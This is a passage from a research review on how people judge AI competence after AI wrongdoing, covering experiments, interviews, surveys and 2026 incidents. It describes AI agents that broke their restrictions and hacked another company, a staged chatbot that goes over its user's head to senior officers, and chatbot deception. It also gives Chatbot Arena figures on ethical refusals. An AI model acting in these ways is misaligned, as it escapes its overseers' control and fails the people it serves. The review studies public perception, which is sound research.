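In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied a similar effect when algorithms perform badly. They define algorithmic transference as people's tendency to generalise an algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise a person's failure to other people. Their evidence comes from 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants.

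A typical study used a real news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. The state had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Half of the 205 participants read that an algorithm had calculated the new hours, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for the state of Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was similar in a nationally representative sample of 300 people (4.81 against 4.30) and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 against 4.78).

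These numbers alone do not prove that the failure in Arkansas lowered anyone's opinion of Kentucky's algorithm. Everyone in the studies read about a failure, and people might expect more errors from an algorithm than from a person even without reading about a failure. Longoni and colleagues partly addressed this in later studies by telling participants that 35 to 40 per cent of benefit calculations are inaccurate on average. The gap remained, at 5.44 against 4.77 in a study with 502 people, but the figure did not separate algorithms' errors from people's. The sabotage experiments are stronger in this respect because they include a neutral version as a baseline.

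The failures also made people reluctant to use public services. In a sample of 201 parents and expectant parents, some read about a faulty algorithm and imagined their own state using an algorithm for family benefits. Their reluctance to apply averaged 3.97 on a scale from 1 to 7. It averaged 2.93 among those who read about a person's mistakes and imagined a person handling their claim. In a mediation analysis, expected errors accounted for only about 30 per cent of that difference. The rest could be a wish not to have a machine decide one's benefits.

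### Do people think all AIs are alike?

Both research teams suspect that people see AIs as a homogeneous group. Psychologists have long known that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Someone who thinks AIs are much the same would take a fault in one as evidence that the others share it.

Longoni and colleagues measured this belief, while *The AI Double Standard* only offers it as an explanation. In the study with 502 people, participants rated how similar algorithms doing benefit work are to one another at 5.60 out of 7, and rated people doing the same work at 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap in expected errors. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured by a 16-question test, made no reliable difference.

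A better test tried to change the belief that the algorithms were alike. Of 403 participants, half read an added note that different states use different contractors and that the algorithms (or people) therefore have very little in common. Without the note, participants rated the second algorithm's chance of error at 5.28 and the second person's at 4.39. With it, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If participants distrusted algorithms in general, the gap should have remained. However, the note said outright that it would be hard to put these algorithms in one group, so some participants may have given the answer it suggested.

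Giving the AI a personal name protected other AIs much less than this note did. Opinion of AIs in general fell almost as much after an AI called Ezal did wrong as opinion of chatbots had fallen after an unnamed chatbot did. Wrongdoing by a human called Ezal did not lower opinion of humans in the same way. The name may be the reason, but the second experiment also widened the group from assistants to all humans and had participants rate AIs alongside them, and either change could explain the result.

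Other differences in how a system is described have larger effects. In a study with 304 people, those who read about a faulty algorithm in Michigan rated the chance of error in Ohio at 5.39 if an algorithm would decide there, but only 4.30 if an algorithm would assist a person who made the final decision. Longoni and colleagues think that adding a person stops people from seeing the system as part of an alien group. Perhaps participants expected the person to catch mistakes. In another study, people expected less trouble from a second brand after a brand's failure (4.21) than from a second algorithm after an algorithm's failure (5.14). They mostly assumed that people had made the brand's decisions. A scandal reported as a company's misconduct may therefore lower opinion of other AI systems less than the same scandal reported as an AI's misconduct.

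*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer explanation. Across four experiments, people again generalised errors by AI more broadly than errors by humans. The paper attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors. On this view, a human clerk in Kentucky might read about the scandal in Arkansas and take more care, but an algorithm would carry on as before. This explanation is compatible with the earlier one, because the belief that no AI learns from its mistakes is a belief about what all AIs share. However, it suggests a different remedy. A company that wants to limit the damage from a rival's failure could show that it has already fixed the fault, rather than stress how its product differs.

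Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, designed an experiment to test whether one algorithm's poor performance makes people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) report in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* that it did.

Biswas and colleagues studied a single system that checked grammar, planned travel and answered questions about pictures. Their 240 participants estimated its accuracy throughout. Participants whose final estimate for one job was 10 points higher tended to begin the next job with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Much of this link may come from lasting differences between optimists and sceptics, because it nearly vanished when the researchers looked only at changes within each participant. The system's actual accuracy had a smaller effect. An extra 10 points on one job raised the starting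 estimate for the next by about 0.9 points. If so little carries over within one system, people may not treat all AIs as interchangeable when they can watch each one at work.

### From one system's morals to another's competence

Neither the sabotage experiments nor the government studies tested whether immoral conduct by one AI makes another seem less competent. The sabotage experiments measured expected conduct and moral standing after a moral violation, and the government studies measured expected errors after earlier errors. Adding a question about skill to the sabotage story would not settle the matter, because the immoral assistant also fell behind with its work, and participants could have thought it was bad at its job for that reason alone.

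One way this could happen is that people first decide other AIs are immoral too, and then rate them as less intelligent for it. A rough calculation suggests that this effect would be small. The sabotage made AIs in general seem about 1.1 points more suspect, and in Myers and Everett's first experiment each point of an AI's rated morality corresponded to 0.20 points of its rated intelligence. Multiplying the two gives a drop of about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. The studies used different questions, so the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

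Misconduct can also lower opinion of other systems more directly, if observers take it for a malfunction and expect the same malfunction elsewhere. A reader who learns that one bank's loan program rejects too many applicants from an ethnic minority may think that it miscalculates their risk, and that other banks' programs do too. Several of the government failures were injustices as well as errors. In the story that the technology workers read, a faulty system in Michigan wrongly accused a man of unemployment fraud while his pregnant wife was on bed rest, and the couple went bankrupt. But readers of a bland account, which said only that most of an algorithm's calculations were wrong, expected errors from the next algorithm at least as strongly (5.44 against 5.30). This is weak evidence because the samples differed, but it suggests that the errors lowered expectations more than the injustice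 did.

One system's wrongdoing could also make other systems seem more competent. An assistant that plants malicious software to excuse its delays has made a plan and foreseen how its employer would react. People who did not know that chatbots could do this might conclude that other chatbots are smarter than they had thought. Similarly, viewers of the Battleship videos rated the robot as slightly more intelligent when it cheated.

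An experiment could separate these possibilities by describing two systems from different makers and asking participants to rate the skill of the second. The first system would either break a moral norm or behave normally, with the same record of accuracy in both cases. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group to detect a drop of 0.2 points reliably, more than twice as many as in any group of the sabotage experiments.

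## What people say in interviews and surveys

Rating scales measure how far people mark a system down after it misbehaves, but researchers need people's own words to learn what they were thinking. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The interviewees included a nurse, a web developer and several students.

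Banks began the interviews by asking participants what language models are and how they used them, then how these systems can be good and bad. Finally, participants looked at screenshots of seven staged conversations in which a chatbot broke a moral norm. They said whether its behaviour was good or bad, moral or immoral, and why.

Only about a third of participants mentioned any bad behaviour in reply to the most general questions. When Banks asked directly how AI can be bad, all but two gave an example. The most common complaint, with 25 mentions, was inaccurate or untrustworthy information. Harm to people's welfare had 13 mentions, loss of privacy or control 12, and bias 10. The most common complaint was therefore also about competence, since giving correct answers is much of a chatbot's job. The wording of the question may have encouraged such answers, because "bad" can mean either immoral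 or poor at a task.

### Moral wrongs as poor service

Participants mostly recognised the kind of wrong in each staged conversation, but they also complained that the chatbot was not doing its job. Banks calls this non-performance, which covers poor answers, refusals and doing something other than what the user asked. Participants made this complaint in response to very different moral violations.

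In the harm conversation, a user who has had a rough day asks for a confidence boost, and the chatbot suggests that the user may be a flop and that other people may find them exhausting. Participants mentioned the injury to the user 20 times, often because the user was already feeling low. They also mentioned 12 times that the chatbot had not done what it was asked, since it criticized the user instead of encouraging them.

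In the subversion conversation, which has a military setting, a user asks a chatbot to analyse the weather and advise whether to advance. The chatbot does so, but then bypasses the user and goes to senior officers on the grounds that its own analysis is superior. Participants mentioned resistance to authority and non-performance 17 times each.

In the degradation conversation, a user wants help structuring a paper. The chatbot recommends disorder and contradiction, and calls logical consistency a prison. Participants mentioned non-performance 27 times and suggested 13 times that something was wrong with the chatbot, for instance that it had been hacked or badly trained. Many said they would switch to another model.

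| Staged violation | Did the chatbot do what the user asked? | People who called it bad (of 28) | Mentions of non-performance | People who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (demoralising a sad user) | No | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Unfairness (apparently rigging a coin toss for an answer) | No | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Subversion (going over the user's head) | Yes | 20 | 17 | 9 |
| Betrayal (using the user's chats for profit) | Yes | 6 | Not counted | Not counted |
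| Degradation (illogical writing advice) | No | 25 | 27 | 19 |
| Oppression (locking a worker out of leisure activities) | No | 21 | 16 | 10 |
| Dishonesty (inventing holiday attractions) | No | 15 | 10 | 6 |

These counts are seriously confounded, because in five of the seven conversations the chatbot both broke a moral norm and failed to do what the user asked. Participants who complained of non-performance may just have been describing what they saw. Degradation has the highest count but is the weakest evidence, because bad advice about a paper is hardly immoral.

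The subversion conversation is more informative because the chatbot did the analysis and nine people still complained about its performance. But Banks's category for that conversation also includes taking unnecessary action and probably overlooking the context. Some of the nine may have doubted the chatbot's judgment, which is reasonable when a machine overrules a soldier.

The betrayal conversation also combines good service with a moral violation. The chatbot answers the user's question well, then reveals that it is using the entire chat history to improve itself and make more money. Only six people called this bad. Another six called it good, mainly because the chatbot had followed instructions and performed its function. Most of the rest had mixed feelings. People may be lenient towards a chatbot that does its job, or they may already have assumed that companies use their chats. Some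 participants said the user should have known.

People do not always complain about poor service, however. In the unfairness conversation, the chatbot made the user gamble for an answer and then withheld it, but only four people criticized it for failing to do its job. One said that "AI is supposed to go straight to the point and answer the question". Most of the other criticism was about trickery and secrecy.

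A researcher could remove the confound by varying the quality of a chatbot's service independently of its morals. Some participants would see a chatbot plan an excellent holiday while secretly selling the user's messages to advertisers, and others would see it plan the same holiday without selling them. Two more groups would see a poor holiday plan, with and without the secret sale. If people complained about the excellent planner's performance more often when it sold the messages, the quality of the plan could not explain the difference.

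Interviews are also limited evidence about causes because, like Nisbett and Wilson's students, Banks's participants may not have known what shaped their opinions. Someone who dislikes an insulting chatbot may say that it ignored the request, since that sounds like a better reason. Only Banks sorted the answers into themes, and nobody rated the chatbots' competence. The counts show that people describe moral wrongs as poor service, but not how much those wrongs lower their estimate of a system's skill.

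### A disobedient tool as a faulty tool

People usually distinguish between someone who cannot do a job and someone who will not. A translator who refuses to translate a threatening letter is no worse at translating. A kettle has no reasons for refusing, so if it doesn't heat water, it is broken.

People who think of a chatbot as a tool may count refusing, deceiving and overstepping as malfunctions. Banks similarly argues that poor performance and rudeness both violate an AI's purpose, which is to be a useful, low-risk helper that is generally obedient and fairly friendly. One participant compared AI to a bag of company documents, which can supply information but should not be able to "reach its hands out of the bag". On this explanation, misconduct lowers perceived competence without any halo effect, because behaving properly is part of what the tool is supposed to do.

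In the dishonesty conversation, a chatbot planning a trip to Hawaii recommends a hotel inside a volcano and describes a rare species of flying dog. Participants treated this as an unintended error 19 times and as deception only 7 times. Everett and colleagues note that chatbots have a reputation for "lying" because they produce false statements. A false statement may therefore lower moral trust among users who see it as a lie and performance trust among those who see it as a mistake.

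The interviews also offer some support for Stellar and Willer's explanation that wrongdoers seem to lack social intelligence. Participants criticised chatbots in every conversation for rudeness or other inappropriate social behaviour, and some said that the subversive chatbot could not understand the consequences of what it did. A chatbot that misreads people could seem unfit for any task that involves them.

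The two explanations predict different results for a chatbot that manipulates people skilfully. Suppose a shop's chatbot lies to customers about how many items are left, and sales rise. The chatbot seems to understand people very well, so the social intelligence explanation gives no clear reason to think it less competent. If misconduct counts as malfunction, the judgment depends on whom the chatbot is supposed to serve. The shop's owner may think it works perfectly, while a customer who wanted honest advice may think it is useless. A pure horn effect would lower the owner's rating too, if the owner disapproved of the lies.

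That last condition may be hard to meet. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as immoral or unjust if they benefited from it. So an experimenter would have to check that both the owner and the customer thought the lies were wrong before comparing their competence ratings.

The same reasoning applies to the loan-screening system. Its discrimination is a fault in the product if the bank asked for equal treatment of applicants as well as accurate predictions, but not if the bank asked only for accurate predictions. Two people who agree about every fact could therefore rate the system's competence differently if they have different ideas of its job. Their answers to "How competent is this system?" wouldn't show which job they had in mind, so a more specific question, such as "How well does it predict who will repay?", would be clearer.

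Some of the earlier experiments fit the malfunction explanation. In the military game, students ended up giving their partner about the same ability rating whether it had led them towards explosives because of a weak sensor or because it had chosen to take the risk. For someone who wants a safe route, a guide that ignores danger is no more useful than one that cannot detect it. But students judged human and robot partners similarly, so this reasoning may apply to anyone who works for somebody else. Stasiuk and colleagues made a similar suggestion about mechanics and financial advisers, whose job includes serving the client's interests.

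The malfunction explanation fails for Stellar and Willer's shoplifters and adulterers, who did nothing wrong at work and still seemed less competent. But AI systems have no private life, and most of the wrongs they commit happen while they are doing something for a user or an owner, so the explanation should apply to them more often than to people. The closest thing to private misconduct would be bad behaviour on an unrelated task. If people heard that a chatbot had insulted a user and then expected it to translate less accurately, a malfunction in conversation would fully explain their answer only if they thought the same fault affected both tasks.

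Banks also suggests that people hold AI to a stricter standard because they expect machines to be consistently helpful and pleasant, while they expect human assistants to have bad days and make mistakes. The interviews cannot test this because nobody discussed a human assistant who behaved the same way.

### How surveys define trust

Surveys reach many more people than interviews but often ask about trust, a word that covers both skill and character. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) asked Africans to describe briefly what trust meant to them. One answer defined it as a belief that a person is good, honest and harmless, or that a thing is safe and reliable. An AI system could fall under either half of that definition. Other answers linked trust to truth, which more people described as honesty than as freedom from errors.

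Researchers' questionnaires also differ in whether they separate performance from morality. Everett and colleagues compare 12 scales for measuring trust in AI and other automated systems. Six include questions about both, and two of those six do not separate the answers into subscales. One of these two is widely used and includes questions about whether a system is reliable and whether it has integrity.

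A single score that averages performance and morality items can make a moral scandal look like a loss of confidence in a system's skill. Suppose a questionnaire has six items of each type, all scored from 1 to 7. If a scandal lowers every morality item by 2 points and leaves the performance items unchanged, the average falls by 1 point. It would also fall by 1 point if every item fell by 1 point. A researcher who reports only the average could not distinguish the first result, which would support moral decoupling, from the second, which would look like a horn effect.

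### Performance and morality across 20 systems

The importance of morality to trust also depends on the system. Everett and colleagues summarise a study of 20 AI systems, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence Is Agent-Specific and Multidimensional* (Claessens and Everett, 2026), in which people who gave higher ratings for performance or for morality also tended to trust the system more. Performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some systems, such as the AI in Google Maps, while morality was the stronger one for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

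Other research in the review fits this pattern. A meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies, found that AI performance predicted trust in all five categories of system, but predicted it better for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for chatbots and social robots. Although autonomous weapons could be more efficient than human soldiers, Everett and colleagues also cite evidence that people strongly distrust them, largely because the weapons seem less moral.

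People can distrust killer drones without doubting their skill. Someone might distrust a drone because they believe it finds its target every time. A strong link between morality and trust therefore does not imply a link between morality and perceived competence. To find the second link, researchers have to compare ratings of morality with ratings of performance rather than with ratings of overall trust.

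The weaker correlation between moral ratings and trust for Google Maps does not show that people would ignore misconduct by the app. If nearly everyone thinks a map app is morally harmless, their moral ratings vary too little to predict much about their trust. Their opinions might change sharply after news that the app had secretly sold records of their movements to an insurer.

Like Thorndike's, these correlations also cannot show that one judgment influenced another. Statistical models can estimate how strongly perceived morality is associated with trust among people who give the same performance rating, but they cannot show which judgment came first. If a scandal lowered perceived performance, and that lowered trust, adjusting for performance would hide part of the scandal's effect on trust.

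Experiments avoid this difficulty by deliberately changing one quality, as the trust game in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* did with warmth and competence. Nobody has done the same for morality and competence in 20 real systems, and it would be difficult because people already have opinions about many of them.

### Ratings of 14 AIs and 12 other entities

Surveys that never mention trust can show whether people have one overall opinion of an AI or several separate ones. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans about 14 AIs, including ChatGPT, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and a Tesla Full Self-Driving car. The survey also covered 12 other entities for comparison, including an adult human, a chimpanzee, a corporation and a rock. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each of 13 entities,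 chosen at random from the 26.

Participants answered two questions about each of four qualities, on scales from 0 to 100. Agency was the ability to make plans, work towards goals and exercise self-control. Experience was the ability to feel pain and pleasure. Moral agency covered how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Moral patiency covered how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved.

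People rated one AI highest in agency but held a different one most responsible. Cicero, Meta's program for playing the strategy game Diplomacy, had the highest agency score of any AI (39.42) but the third-lowest moral agency score. The Tesla had the highest moral agency score of any AI at 54.58, similar to a chimpanzee's, while an adult human scored 94.28 and the Roomba 23.20. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the potential for harm may matter, since a car can kill people, unlike a program that plays a board game.

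Within the AI ratings, each extra point of agency went with 0.28 more points of moral agency, with experience held constant. The 14 AIs' average agency scores ranged from 21.85 to 39.42, a difference of about 18 points, which would predict a difference of only about 5 points in moral agency. The actual moral agency scores ranged over 31 points, so most of the differences between AIs in perceived moral agency must come from something else.

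Four separate qualities also fitted the answers to the eight questions much better than a single one, so participants were judging more than how impressive each AI was overall. They also distinguished between AIs, giving a vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car less similar scores than would be expected from people who believe all AIs are much the same. This may limit how far one system's misconduct lowers opinion of another.

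None of these four qualities is the same as competence. A machine could make plans, for example, without carrying them out well. Moral agency also differs from good character, because a murderer has as much of it as a nurse. The survey therefore shows whom people think they can hold to moral standards, but not whether breaking those standards makes an AI seem less competent.

The malfunction explanation may fit best in cases like a Roomba trapping a cat under a chair, where most owners will probably think that its sensors are faulty. People are more likely to see a moral violation when a self-driving car fails to stop for a pedestrian, though they may also think that the car is faulty. Researchers could describe both incidents to participants, ask them to rate skill and wrongness, and test whether skill ratings fall further when people see a moral violation than when they see only a fault.

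Cicero had the highest agency score, even though its description told participants that it could use deceptive strategies. AlphaZero, a program for board games such as chess, came second, and its description did not mention deception. This comparison is a poor test of the evil genius hypothesis because the two programs differ in many other ways and bluffing is a normal part of Diplomacy. A better test would describe Cicero with and without the deception, or have it cheat by looking at other players' secret orders.

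### Public confidence in ability and in ethics

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries that covered both technical ability and wider moral concerns. The researchers worked at the University of Melbourne and received funding from the university and from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

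*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), a summary by Gillespie and colleagues, reports that people in all 47 countries trusted AI's technical ability to provide helpful output and services more than its safety, security and ethical use. Only 46 per cent of people were willing to trust AI systems, but 66 per cent used AI regularly. The team thinks the gap between confidence in AI's ability and concern about its wider effects helps explain why people use systems they don't fully trust.

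The gap shows that people can distinguish what AI can do from whether it is safe and ethical. If they answered every question from a single opinion of AI, the two sets of ratings should have been about equal. Moral concern has not reduced confidence in AI's technical ability to the same low level.

A gap between the average ratings of AI's ability and its ethics does not rule out a halo or horn effect. Suppose three people rate AI's ability at 6, 4 and 2 out of 7 and its ethics at 5, 3 and 1. Each person rates ethics one point lower than ability, so the averages differ, but the correlation between the two ratings is +1. A strong halo effect could produce that correlation, but so could general enthusiasm for technology.

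Enthusiasm is a plausible explanation because attitudes to AI differ widely between groups. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced economies. People in emerging economies also used AI more and reported more benefits from it. Younger people, people with higher incomes and people with a university education also trusted and used AI more. If these groups also rate AI's ability and ethics more highly, the two ratings will be correlated across the whole sample, even if neither influences the other.

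The poll also cannot show how highly people would have rated AI's ability if they had no moral worries. Those worries might have lowered confidence in its technical skill by half a point and still left it higher than confidence in its ethics. Measuring that effect would require an experiment, or ratings from before and after a scandal.

Concern about safety and ethical use is also different from low moral trust in an AI system. Someone who worries about safety may be thinking of hackers, and someone who worries about ethics may distrust the companies that use AI. A person can think that a chatbot is capable and honest and still expect its owner to misuse it. Seventeen of Banks's 28 participants made this distinction, blaming some of the problems on how people use language models, and one called this "a people problem".

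The answers are also nearly two years old. Everett and colleagues warn that findings about trust in AI can go out of date because the systems change quickly. In early 2025, someone who thought AI was more capable than ethical may have been thinking of a chatbot that answered questions. By late 2026, the same person might be thinking of an agent that works alone for a day, which has many more chances to overstep its instructions while doing its job well.

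## Ratings and use of deployed systems after wrongdoing

Surveys record opinions, but a real scandal also shows what people do when a product they use turns out to have behaved badly. Users are responding to a real system rather than a fictional one such as OmegaAI, and they have no researcher to please. Market research firms estimate downloads, deletions and active users for popular apps, so researchers can often compare the weeks before and after a scandal even though nobody planned a study.

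The figures are hard to interpret because a scandal usually changes more than a product's reputation. It brings publicity, the company may change the price or remove a feature, and regulators may investigate. Usage figures also don't show whether people avoid the product because they think it works badly or because they object to it on principle.

Comparing the product with a rival helps with part of this problem. Suppose a chatbot's downloads rise by 30 per cent in the month after a scandal, while a rival's rise by 50 per cent. Economists call the 20-point gap a difference in differences. It estimates the effect of the scandal if the two products would otherwise have grown equally fast and the scandal did not affect the rival. The second condition often fails, because users who leave one chatbot may move to another, or may come to distrust all of them.

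Download figures would not help researchers study reactions to the loan-screening system, because the bank chooses it, not the applicants. They would instead have to survey people before and after a newspaper exposed the system's discrimination. Usage records are more informative for chatbots, because people choose them for themselves.

### Grok gained users during a scandal

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to alter photos of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports estimates that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

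Grok's audience grew during the scandal. According to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), which used data from the research firm Apptopia, its share of the US chatbot market was 1.9 per cent in January 2025 and had reached 14 per cent by December. The newsletter Big Technology gives a lower share for December, and the news site Aigazine (2026) reports estimates from another firm, Similarweb. All of them show a rise in January 2026:

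| Measure | Reported by | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market share | Reuters | 14% | 17.8% |
| Market share | Big Technology | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Downloads per day | Big Technology | About 500,000 (late in the month) | Nearly 1 million (early in the month) |
| Downloads per month | Aigazine | About 11 million | About 16 million |
| Monthly active users | Aigazine | About 47 million | Just over 60 million |

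Some of this growth would probably have happened anyway. January was Grok's fourth month of growth in a row, and Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* describes it as a strong month for AI apps in general. Google's Gemini is a useful comparison because it had no similar scandal. Fortune (2026) reports that monthly visits to Gemini's website rose by 28 per cent in December and first passed 2 billion in January. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by almost 6 per cent in December, then recovered.

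However, growth across the whole market cannot explain why Grok's *share* of it rose. Based on the Reuters figures, that share rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points a month between January and December 2025, then by 3.8 points in January 2026. The scandal therefore did not stop Grok from growing, and may have helped it.

This growth doesn't mean people thought Grok was more competent, as the evil genius hypothesis would predict. Some new users may have wanted to make the kind of images that caused the scandal, and others may have been curious after seeing Grok in the news. Disgusted users could also have left without lowering the total. If 5 million of the 47 million users had quit and 18 million new ones had joined, Grok would still have ended January with 60 million.

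xAI's response may have affected the figures too. Sherwood News reports that the company restricted image generation on X to paying users but left the separate Grok app and website largely untouched. People who did not want to pay therefore had a reason to download the app. Over roughly the same period, the app rose from 44th to 4th place in Apple's store, while governments in Europe and India announced investigations and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove it.

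None of these sources reports a rating of Grok's skill. Even if Grok's users had rated it, their views might not have matched the public's. According to Big Technology, 82 per cent of Grok's weekly users were male, and the people in the altered photos were mostly women.

### A boycott over a military contract

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal to supply ChatGPT to the Pentagon for classified work, in place of its rival Anthropic's Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, valued the contract at up to $200 million and reported that users were boycotting ChatGPT in protest.

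The market research firm Sensor Tower (2026) estimated that the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT from their phones rose by 295 per cent from Friday to Saturday. Over the four days from Saturday, deletions averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days. New US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the country that weekend.

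A large percentage rise in deletions can still involve a small share of users. If one user in a thousand normally deletes the app on a given day, a rise of 295 per cent means about four in a thousand did so. The percentages alone cannot show what share of its users ChatGPT lost.

Claude is also a poor baseline because Anthropic had declined a partnership with the Pentagon. The same news that made OpenAI look bad to many people made Anthropic look principled, so the gap between the two apps reflects both a penalty for OpenAI and credit for Anthropic. Gemini's figures for the same weekend would be a better baseline.

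The app-store reviews reveal more about competence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the number of one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store grew by 775 per cent on the Saturday. The app presumably worked about as well as it had on Friday, so a decline in quality is unlikely to explain the increase. Most of the new reviewers were probably protesting against the contract, and many may have thought as highly of ChatGPT's abilities as before. The store's single five-star scale did not let them rate those abilities separately.

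Someone who looks up ChatGPT a month later and sees a low average rating may not know about the protest and may conclude that the app works badly. One group's moral judgment can therefore lower another group's perception of the app's competence, even if the protesters themselves judged morality and competence separately.

This case is only partly about an AI system's misconduct, because OpenAI signed the contract, ChatGPT did nothing wrong that weekend, and people disagree about whether the deal was wrong at all. The facts also changed quickly after the scandal, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. Any later recovery could have come from the amendment, from fading publicity or from users missing the app.

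### Hacks that required skill

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. PBS News' *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026) describes hundreds of AI agents that violated their restrictions and carried out the attack without being instructed to. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reports that by mid-August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed hacks by their agents.

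Breaking into a company's computers takes skill, so this misconduct was also evidence of ability. Viewers of the Battleship videos may have credited the cheating robot with intelligence for a similar reason. But the agents also failed to stay within the limits OpenAI had set, which people who think of an AI system as a tool could see as a malfunction. A person could reasonably decide that the agents are excellent at hacking and bad at following instructions, and a single question about their competence would not capture that opinion.

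OpenAI and the press mostly treated the hacks as a sign of growing ability. In *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*, Rowe (2026) quotes OpenAI's prediction that such attacks will become more common with "increasingly cyber-capable models". CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) has "even more powerful" AI in its headline. These statements come from a company and from experts, and the public may have interpreted the hacks differently.

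Polls taken that autumn were mainly about danger. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about 8 in 10 Americans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

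In March, before the hacks, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). When Quinnipiac asked again after the disclosures, the figure was 53 per cent. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 4 points between two polls of 1,000 people, so the disclosures had no visible effect on this answer. However, a question about daily life may be a poor way to detect people's reaction, because most probably don't expect an AI agent to hack them personally.

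Other questions may have been more sensitive. *YouGov's Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly (2026)* reports a poll from mid-September, and its title describes both hope and growing worry. In another question from Quinnipiac, even after a summer of news about rogue agents, 52 per cent of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous agents.

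None of these results shows whether the hacks made AI seem more skilled. Fear of an AI system suggests that people think it can do damage, but they could also fear a powerful system that constantly makes mistakes. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans increasingly see AI as comparable to people, but this could equally be because they are using better products. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5 per cent of respondents at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". People who believe this might assume that somebody ordered the hacks.

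A pollster could ask separately whether the hacks make AI seem more or less capable, more or less dangerous, and more or less likely to malfunction. A single question that made people choose one of the three would hide that many may believe all of them. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, could read a short account of the hacks before answering general questions about AI's abilities, while the other half read about something unrelated. Other events between March and September would then not affect the comparison. This experiment would work less well if most people already knew about the hacks.

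### Votes against chatbots that refuse

Chatbots usually lose votes when they refuse requests on ethical grounds, even though their makers intend these refusals as good conduct, which is close to the opposite of wrongdoing. If a good moral impression raised opinions of everything else about a chatbot, refusals might earn it some credit instead.

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed chatbots, and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 single-request comparisons from the site. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program to label the rest. The program agreed with his labels on 88 per cent of the answers kept back for testing.

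Pasch distinguished ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as saying that the chatbot cannot look up today's gold price. He also counted disclaimers, in which the chatbot warns the user but still tries to answer.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
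| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

Ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones, although neither kind gives users what they asked for. After adjusting for which chatbots were competing, the length of their answers and how closely the answers matched the request, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical refusal. He suggests that ethical refusals seem moralising or paternalistic because they imply a judgment of the user.

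The type of request may also explain part of the difference. When a chatbot admits it cannot look up the gold price, the competing chatbot may invent one, and some voters will prefer the honest answer. A chatbot that declines to write a rude joke has no such advantage over one that writes it.

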